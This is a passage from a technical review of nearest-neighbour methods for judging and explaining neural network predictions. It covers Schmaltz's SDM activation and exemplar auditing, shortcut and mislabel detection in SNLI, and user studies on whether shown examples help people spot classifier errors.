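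Venn-ADMIT's advantage over other methods is less clear elsewhere. On tweets, a conformal method that weights calibration examples near the input more heavily was 94% accurate at 28% coverage, practically the same as Venn-ADMIT. On the second protein test set, Venn-ADMIT's accuracy for true strands fell short, at 87%. But it made predictions for only about 70 of the 7,256 amino acids in this category (about 1%), so the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

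### Building the signals into the network

In all of this work on surrogates, the original network stays as it was. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, instead builds the signals into the output layer. He starts from the earlier observation that a surrogate tends to disagree with its network where the network is itself unreliable, but no longer fits a weighted sum of neighbours. A new layer, much like the one in the grammar network, takes the network's representation as input and produces a score for each class. Three quantities then determine how confident the output is:

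- Similarity, q, is the same count of consecutive matches as before, except that it can run through the entire training set instead of stopping at 25.
- Distance, d, is a number from 0 to 1. It is the share of calibration examples whose nearest training example was farther away than the new input's. The program computes this share separately for each true class and keeps the smallest. Calibration examples with q at 0 do not count.
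- Magnitude is the new layer's score for a class, z.

The usual softmax gives class i a probability proportional to e raised to the power zᵢ. The Similarity-Distance-Magnitude (SDM) activation changes both the base and the exponent:

SDM(z)ᵢ = (2 + q)^(d · zᵢ) / Σ_c (2 + q)^(d · z_c)

Setting q to e − 2 and d to 1 gives the ordinary softmax. Suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 0.

| q | d | Probability of the first class |
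|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | – | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.9 | above 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Any | 0 | 0.50 |

The scores are the same in every row, and only the support from the training data differs. For given scores, the activation never changes which class comes first unless d is 0, when all classes tie. However, a large score can produce a high probability even without similar training examples. With scores of 10 and 0, q = 0 and d = 0.9, the first class gets a probability of 0.998. A program that accepted any prediction with a probability above 0.95 would accept this one, so the method needs a separate rule for rejecting inputs.

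That rule uses an adjusted q, which combines q with the rank of the output among the calibration outputs. It subtracts from the rank a margin that grows as the number of comparable calibration examples falls, from about 4 percentage points for 1,000 examples to about 14 for 100. The program then raises the minimum adjusted q until, within each true class, at least 95% of the remaining calibration examples have a probability of 0.95 or more for that class. If no minimum achieves this, Schmaltz concludes that the model or the data are not good enough for a 95% target. To allow for chance in training, Schmaltz repeats the procedure with different random splits and starting values and makes the limits stricter if the results vary.

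With two classes, the reasoning behind the search is that the two probabilities add up to one, so they cannot both be 0.95 or more. If the model assigns the true class a probability that high for at least 95% of the examples of that class, it can assign one that high to the wrong class for at most 5%. So the predictions should be right for at least 95% of the accepted examples of each true class. Like the guarantee for Venn-ADMIT, this assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

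How often a given prediction is right also depends on how common the classes are, so the argument alone does not establish it. Schmaltz assumes equal numbers of examples per class in training and calibration. Suppose that, in use, a language model gives 990 acceptable answers and 10 unacceptable ones. If the program wrongly marks 5% of the acceptable answers as unacceptable, it raises about 50 false alarms, five times the number of unacceptable answers. His target requires 95% accuracy for each predicted label as well as for each true one, so the program could miss it if the mix of classes changes, even if the inputs within each class stay the same.

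### From approximating a network to changing it

The new layer replaces the network's output layer and learns from true labels, while the earlier surrogates learned from the network's outputs. Its predictions can therefore differ from the original network's, and the three signals describe how reliable the new predictions are. The layer's weights produce the score, and the neighbours only determine how much to trust it, whereas in the earlier surrogates the neighbours' contributions added up to the output.

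Schmaltz also uses these signals to train the language model itself, in what he calls an SDM network. A verification layer learns to tell acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, using the model's representation at the end of the answer and the average of its representations over all the words. The layer's values of q and d then enter the loss as the model learns to predict each next word of the acceptable answers. This training aims to increase both the model's overall accuracy and the share of answers that the verification layer can accept with high probability.

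The neighbour search takes up most of the additional computing time. If the model always chooses the most probable word, it can skip the search while generating text, because the activation does not affect which word ranks highest. The program can then decide whether to accept the answer using a single search at the end. If it rejects the answer, it could retrieve more information, break the task into smaller parts or ask a person.

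Schmaltz reports that the method's estimates are "remarkably robust" when the test data differ from the training data, and that existing kinds of methods do not reliably reach the accuracy target even when the difference is modest. He works for Reexpress AI, and the method's software is open source under the company's name, so other groups can test the claim. They would need to compare coverage as well as accuracy because, as he acknowledges, a program that rejects every input also meets the accuracy target.

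## What people can find and change by inspecting neighbours

When a program abstains, someone has to examine the case. The nearest stored examples are a natural place to start because they may suggest why the network went wrong. Sometimes the person can then fix the problem by editing the support set, without retraining the network.

### Reading a match

One learner in Schmaltz's test set wrote, "It isn't easy giving an answer at this question." Annotators marked "giving" and "at" as errors, but the network with the constraint on its word scores flagged only "at".

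The closest training word is another "at", in "I'm going to reply at your question", at a distance of 63.3. Schmaltz prints the matched sentence twice, once with the annotators' marks and once with the network's flags, so a reader can check the stored word's label and whether the network flagged it. Both learners wrote "at" where English needs "to", so the stored example supports the flag. A teacher would accept this match, but a program that used the surrogate's distance limit for flagged words, 53.3, would reject it.

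The closest word to the missed error, "giving", is "describing" in "It's very difficult describing all emotion I felt", at a distance of 71.8. The two sentences have the same construction. If the annotators also marked "describing" as an error, the reader has found a construction worth examining. If they did not, one of the two labels may need correcting.

In the network trained on word labels, the closest match for "giving" is another "giving", in "To say nothing about his or her giving advice!" The word is used in a different construction there, so the match is less helpful for understanding the mistake, even though this network is the more accurate one.

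Another learner wrote "booked in Palace Hotel", leaving out "the". The network with the constraint missed the error at "Palace". The closest training word was "Circle" in "to the Circle Theatre", which includes the article. The network may have missed the error because it represents building names similarly with and without "the". A teacher could test this by deleting the article from other sentences that mention buildings and checking whether the network flags the errors.

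### Requiring the nearest example to agree

Schmaltz turns this kind of check into an automatic rule, which he calls exemplar auditing. The program accepts a flag only if the network also flagged the nearest stored word, and that word comes from a sentence with an error:

accept the flag if s > 0, s₁ > 0 and Y₁ = +1

Here s is the network's score for the new word, s₁ is its score for the nearest stored word, and Y₁ is the label of the sentence containing that stored word. If annotators have labelled individual words, a stricter version uses the stored word's own label instead of Y₁.

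Suppose the network flags a correct "at" as an error. The nearest match is another correct "at" that the network also flagged, with a spelling mistake elsewhere in its sentence. The first version accepts the flag because the matched sentence contains an error, while the stricter version rejects it because the matched word is correct.

Neither version of the rule can add a flag, so every remaining flag came from the network. This avoids the problem of a surrogate that gives a different answer from its network, but the rule cannot catch errors the network missed. The table shows the first version's results on the learners' sentences. The last two columns are calculated from the precision and recall.

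| Network | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | False alarms removed | Correct flags removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 47.7 → 56.8 | 36.7 → 26.7 | 45.0 → 46.4 | 49% | 27% |
| With constraint | 54.9 → 63.9 | 29.1 → 20.0 | 46.6 → 44.4 | 53% | 31% |
| With word labels | 75.0 → 85.2 | 31.4 → 21.9 | 58.7 → 53.9 | 64% | 30% |

The rule removes about half or more of the false alarms, but also more than a quarter of the correct flags. F0.5 improves only for the basic network, even though this score weights precision more heavily than recall. The rule would suit a teacher who wants a short list of probable errors, but not a learner who wants to find as many mistakes as possible.

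### Adding news to the support set

The program looks up labels each time it makes a prediction, so an edit to the support set takes effect at once. In the stricter version, which uses the matching rule, relabelling the nearest word as correct removes the flag. Correcting one label in the weighted sum often leaves its prediction unchanged.

Schmaltz tested a much larger edit on the combined test set of learners' sentences and 2,000 correct news sentences. The basic network raised so many false alarms on the news sentences that its F0.5 fell to 23.8. He then added 50,000 other news sentences, also labelled as correct, to the support set without changing the network.

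| Method | F0.5, learners' sentences in support set | F0.5, news added |
|---|---|---|
| Basic network alone | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| K-NN | 26.3 | 40.3 |
| Matching rule, sentence labels | 28.7 | 44.1 |

With word labels, the matching rule reached an F0.5 of 46.9 after the addition. Retraining the network on the learners' sentences and the 50,000 news sentences together gave only 28.6. Retraining also lowered the network's score on learners' sentences alone, from 45.0 to 39.6. Schmaltz suspects that the retrained network was trained on too many correct sentences, so a more balanced mixture might have narrowed the gap.

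The main difficulty with this experiment is that every news sentence in both the support set and the test set is error-free. A program could do very well by recognising news text and never flagging it. If the K-NN had done that and kept its old answers on learners' sentences, it would have scored about 47.0, its score on those sentences alone. Recognising news could therefore account for the entire gain from 26.3 to 40.3.

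The published figures imply that the edit reduced the K-NN's false alarms from about 6,850 to 2,520 and its correct flags from about 2,240 to 1,950. All of the real errors in the test set are in learners' sentences, and the K-NN presumably missed more of them because some of their closest neighbours were now correct news sentences. It is unknown whether the edited K-NN could find a mistake in a news article. Testing this would require adding errors to some of the news sentences in the test set.

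Editing also works better for removing false alarms than for catching missed errors. Suppose a teacher adds twenty correctly labelled sentences with an error that the network misses. The matching rule doesn't use them, because it only checks words that the network has flagged. In the K-NN, the network's score for each added word will probably be negative, since the network misses the error there too. The correct label reverses that word's vote against an error only if γ, the weight on labels, is larger than the absolute value of the score's tanh. Otherwise, the label only weakens the vote. For a score of −0.5, a γ of 0.5 is enough, but for a score of −3, γ has to be almost 1.

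### Changing the support set for film reviews

The same objection applies less to the experiments on film reviews, because the added reviews are both positive and negative. In the revised reviews, small changes reverse the sentiment, such as replacing "amazed" with "annoyed" or "good" with "bad". The task is to find the positive words, defined as the words that differ in the positive version. Schmaltz's network had trained on 3,400 original reviews, with only one label per review.

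He applied the matching rule with support sets of 1,700 original or 1,700 revised reviews. The table gives F0.5.

| Labels used by the rule | Support set | Original test reviews | Revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Whole reviews | Original | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| Whole reviews | Revised | 18.2 | 18.3 |
| Individual words | Original | 34.7 | 28.2 |
| Individual words | Revised | 30.1 | 29.1 |

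Applying the rule with original reviews raised the score on the revised test reviews by 4.6 points. Switching to revised reviews, which match the test data better, added another 2.5 points, but only 0.9 when the rule used word labels. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rule and the word labels rather than from the revised reviews.

Retraining did better than editing when only whole-review labels were available. A network trained on equal numbers of original and revised reviews scored 22.0 on the revised test reviews without any rule, compared with 18.3 for the edited support set. Applying the rule with word labels and revised reviews to the retrained network raised its score to 36.1, so the two approaches can be combined.

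Schmaltz also used a test set that researchers had rewritten themselves. Without the rule, the original network scored 12.3 on it. A support set of only 490 reviews, half original and half revised, raised this to 16.4 with whole-review labels and 24.0 with word labels, so a small set of carefully labelled examples can help. But the scores remain low, and the gains from adding a new kind of review are all smaller than the 14 points that the K-NN gained from news. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but this difference is what one would expect if much of the gain from news came from recognising news text.

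### Finding shortcuts the network has learned

Neighbours can also reveal a problem with the training data as a whole. A common one is a shortcut, or spurious pattern, which is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but is irrelevant to the answer.

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, looked for shortcuts in networks trained on SNLI. As in e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They used Papernot and McDaniel's search for 75 neighbours at each of several layers and measured the share of neighbours that supported the predicted label. They then deleted one word at a time and repeated the search:

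importance of a word = share with the whole input − share without the word

The SNLI network used two layers, giving 150 neighbours. Suppose 135 of them support "contradiction", but only 60 do after someone deletes "sleeping". The share falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so the importance of "sleeping" is 0.5.

Earlier studies had found that certain words in SNLI give away the answer. Contradictions often describe somebody sleeping or use a negative word. Wallace and colleagues' measure of word importance ranked "nobody" first every time it appeared in a contradiction. In some wrong predictions, it gave "wearing" high importance although the answer depended on the colour of a shirt. It ranked most of the known giveaway words higher than a similar measure based on the network's confidence did.

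The researchers knew which words to look for, so this is stronger evidence that the method can confirm a suspected shortcut than that it can discover a new one. The scores also describe the vote among neighbours that replaced the network's output layer. The vote was 81.0% accurate on SNLI and the ordinary network 81.2%, but they could still rely on different words.

In a separate test on film reviews, the method picked out 3.7 words per sentence, compared with 5.8 for the method based on confidence. It was also less easily misled by words such as "terribly" in phrases like "terribly impressive". But when a review expresses the same opinion in several ways, deleting one word hardly changes the neighbours, so the method may not highlight anything.

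In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on 1,666 SNLI pairs and read the training pairs nearest to its mistakes. In one case, the first sentence described a man in a white and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the second said that his feet were not touching the ground. BERT answered "contradiction". The four nearest pairs were all contradictions that mentioned purple together with black.

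Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT associated colours with contradiction. They checked this with LIME, which alters the input to estimate how much each word affects the prediction, and found that colour words had high weights. The neighbours alone would be weak evidence for the association, because two of the nearest pairs for another example also mention black clothes but are labelled "neutral". A reader who sees the same feature in four neighbours should check how common it is under the other labels before drawing a conclusion.

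The researchers then trained BERT on a larger set that included pairs rewritten by paid workers to change the label. BERT then classified the jumping man example correctly, but the neighbours of a new mistake revealed a different shortcut. All four contained "not", and three were contradictions. Rajani and colleagues report that "not" occurred about 37% of the time in the original training data and 60% in the larger set. BERT's accuracy on implied sentences with a negation dropped by 10%. This finding is the more convincing one because the researchers followed up the pattern with a count and a measured loss of accuracy.

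Schmaltz found similar traces of rewriting in film reviews. A network could tell original reviews from revised ones about 80% of the time, and by its word scores, "not" was the most distinctive word in the revised reviews. Simply counting words would not have revealed this, because "not" appeared about equally often in both versions, 217 times in the originals and 229 in the revisions.

Rajani and colleagues also tested whether the training pairs that appear most often as neighbours matter to the network. They removed the top 10% and retrained BERT, repeating this with three random seeds. Performance fell by 4.6% on average, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Unlike Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment, this one has a random control, so it is fairly good evidence that frequently retrieved examples are more important than average. But it measures overall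 performance after removing about 167 pairs, so it does not show that a particular neighbour caused a particular prediction.

### Finding wrong labels

A wrong label tends to stand out among its neighbours. To test whether this could help people clean up a data set, Rajani and colleagues gave 10% of the 1,666 training pairs a wrong label. They found the nearest training pair for each example in a separate development set. If BERT's prediction for the example differed from that pair's label, they flagged the pair as possibly mislabelled.

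The precision was 0.84 and the recall 0.73. With about 167 wrong labels, this means roughly 145 examples were flagged, of which about 122 were mislabelled. The usual alternative is to check the examples with the highest training loss first, but finding as many wrong labels that way would mean checking about 65% of the training set, or nearly 1,100 pairs. One possible reason is that BERT had memorised some of the wrong labels, which would give them a low loss.

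Labels changed at random are probably easier to find than real mistakes, which often occur where the right answer is unclear. Rajani and colleagues also applied the method to the set with rewritten pairs and printed a sample of the suspect labels. One label says that a young woman listening to music in a crowd implies that "a young woman decided to leave home", which is plainly wrong. Another marks a

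 description of a rider with no gloves as contradicting the statement that a rider has biking gloves, which is right. They acknowledge that not all the suspect labels are wrong but give no precision for this set. The method is useful for deciding which labels to check first, but it should not be used to change them automatically.

### Whether people notice wrong predictions

Researchers can spend hours studying neighbours and then test their suspicions with other tools, but an ordinary user has to decide whether to accept a prediction after seeing a few neighbours for several seconds. The evidence that neighbours help ordinary users make this decision is much weaker.

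Kenny and colleagues asked people to judge a network's classifications of handwritten digits from MNIST. Some of them also saw the nearest training images, which a twin system had selected. Seeing these neighbours did not affect how people judged correct classifications. People who saw them still recognised wrong classifications as mistakes, but rated them as more correct than the other participants did. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect in two experiments with 349 people. It also found that people trusted the classifier less once its error rate rose above 4%.

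This reaction is understandable, but a tool for catching errors should produce the opposite. If the network reads an untidy "4" as a "9", the neighbours may be several 9s that look much like it, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. That may help someone who wants to know how the mistake happened, but it could also persuade a less confident user to accept it.

Everyone in these studies could read the digits without help. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, compared MNIST with digits in Kannada, an Indian script that their participants were unlikely to know. They recruited 96 native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland. Participants first saw the average image of each digit. Each person then judged 21 classifications from each data set, of which 9 were wrong, and always saw three neighbours.

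With Kannada digits, people found it harder to tell right classifications from wrong ones and took longer to respond. Their ratings of how helpful the neighbours were also changed. Unfamiliar material therefore made the task harder, but nobody judged the digits without neighbours, so the study could not test whether the neighbours made up for any of that difficulty.

In their 2025 study, Ford and Keane tried to help people by choosing different examples. They gave 98 people 36 classifications of Kannada digits, half of them wrong. One group saw the three nearest neighbours from the twin system, and the other saw three images more typical of the predicted digit. People rated their agreement with each classification from 1 to 5.

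| Measure | Nearest neighbours | More typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Average rating of wrong classifications | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Right judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Wrong judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per item | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The remaining judgements were presumably neutral. With ordinary neighbours, the average rating of wrong classifications was just below 3, the middle of the scale. Typical examples lowered it by 0.34, or about 0.6 standard deviations, without making people doubt correct classifications. This moderate effect meant about two more right judgements out of 36.

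People who saw the typical examples did not rate them as significantly more helpful, and the two groups did not differ significantly in trust or satisfaction. Helpfulness ratings alone would not have shown the improvement. Both groups also rated the examples as much less helpful for wrong classifications (3.1 to 3.3) than for correct ones (4.3 to 4.4), although help matters most when the classification is wrong.

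The study again had no group without examples. The improvement may have come simply from seeing what the predicted digit normally looks like. If so, a fixed reference chart might work as well as examples chosen for each image.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared people who saw neighbours with people who did not. The 320 participants had to decide whether a network had labelled a photograph correctly. All of them saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the important parts of the photograph, and others saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. One experiment used ImageNet, with 1,000 kinds of object, and the other used 120 breeds of dog. The table gives the average share of correct decisions.

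| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and heat map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people who were shown neighbours did best, 3.6 points (about half a standard deviation) ahead of those who saw only the model's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues report that neighbours were significantly better than the GradCAM and prominent-object heat maps, but they do not list the difference from confidence alone as significant. In a smaller study, 11 AI experts also found neighbours more useful than GradCAM.

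On dogs, seeing neighbours lowered people's accuracy by 4.5 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with people who saw only the confidence, a significant difference. Most people know what a teapot looks like but cannot tell similar breeds apart. If the network confuses two breeds, the closest photographs from the wrong breed may look convincingly like the dog being classified.

Choosing the nearest images may be part of the problem. Before each question, every participant saw a short definition and three random training images from the predicted class. People in the neighbour group therefore already had some idea of what the breed looked like, but the three closest matches still lowered their accuracy. Ford and Keane's typical examples made a mismatch easier to see.

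The scores on dogs are also low in absolute terms. Two thirds of the test photographs had a wrong label, half of those because the researchers had altered the image to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group. The participants did not know how many labels were wrong, but the result suggests that they accepted too many wrong ones, with or without an explanation. On unaltered photographs of dogs, a program that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% was right 81.1% of the time. People who saw the confidence, with or without a heat map, did worse.

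In the dog experiment and in Ford and Keane's 2025 study, the neighbours came only from the predicted class, so users never saw a stored example that contradicted the prediction. Schmaltz's grammar search can return neighbours from either class. If the network flags a correct word, several of the eight nearest words may also be correct uses, which is a much clearer warning than three examples that all agree with the network. No published study appears to have tested whether people notice wrong predictions more often when they see neighbours with conflicting labels.
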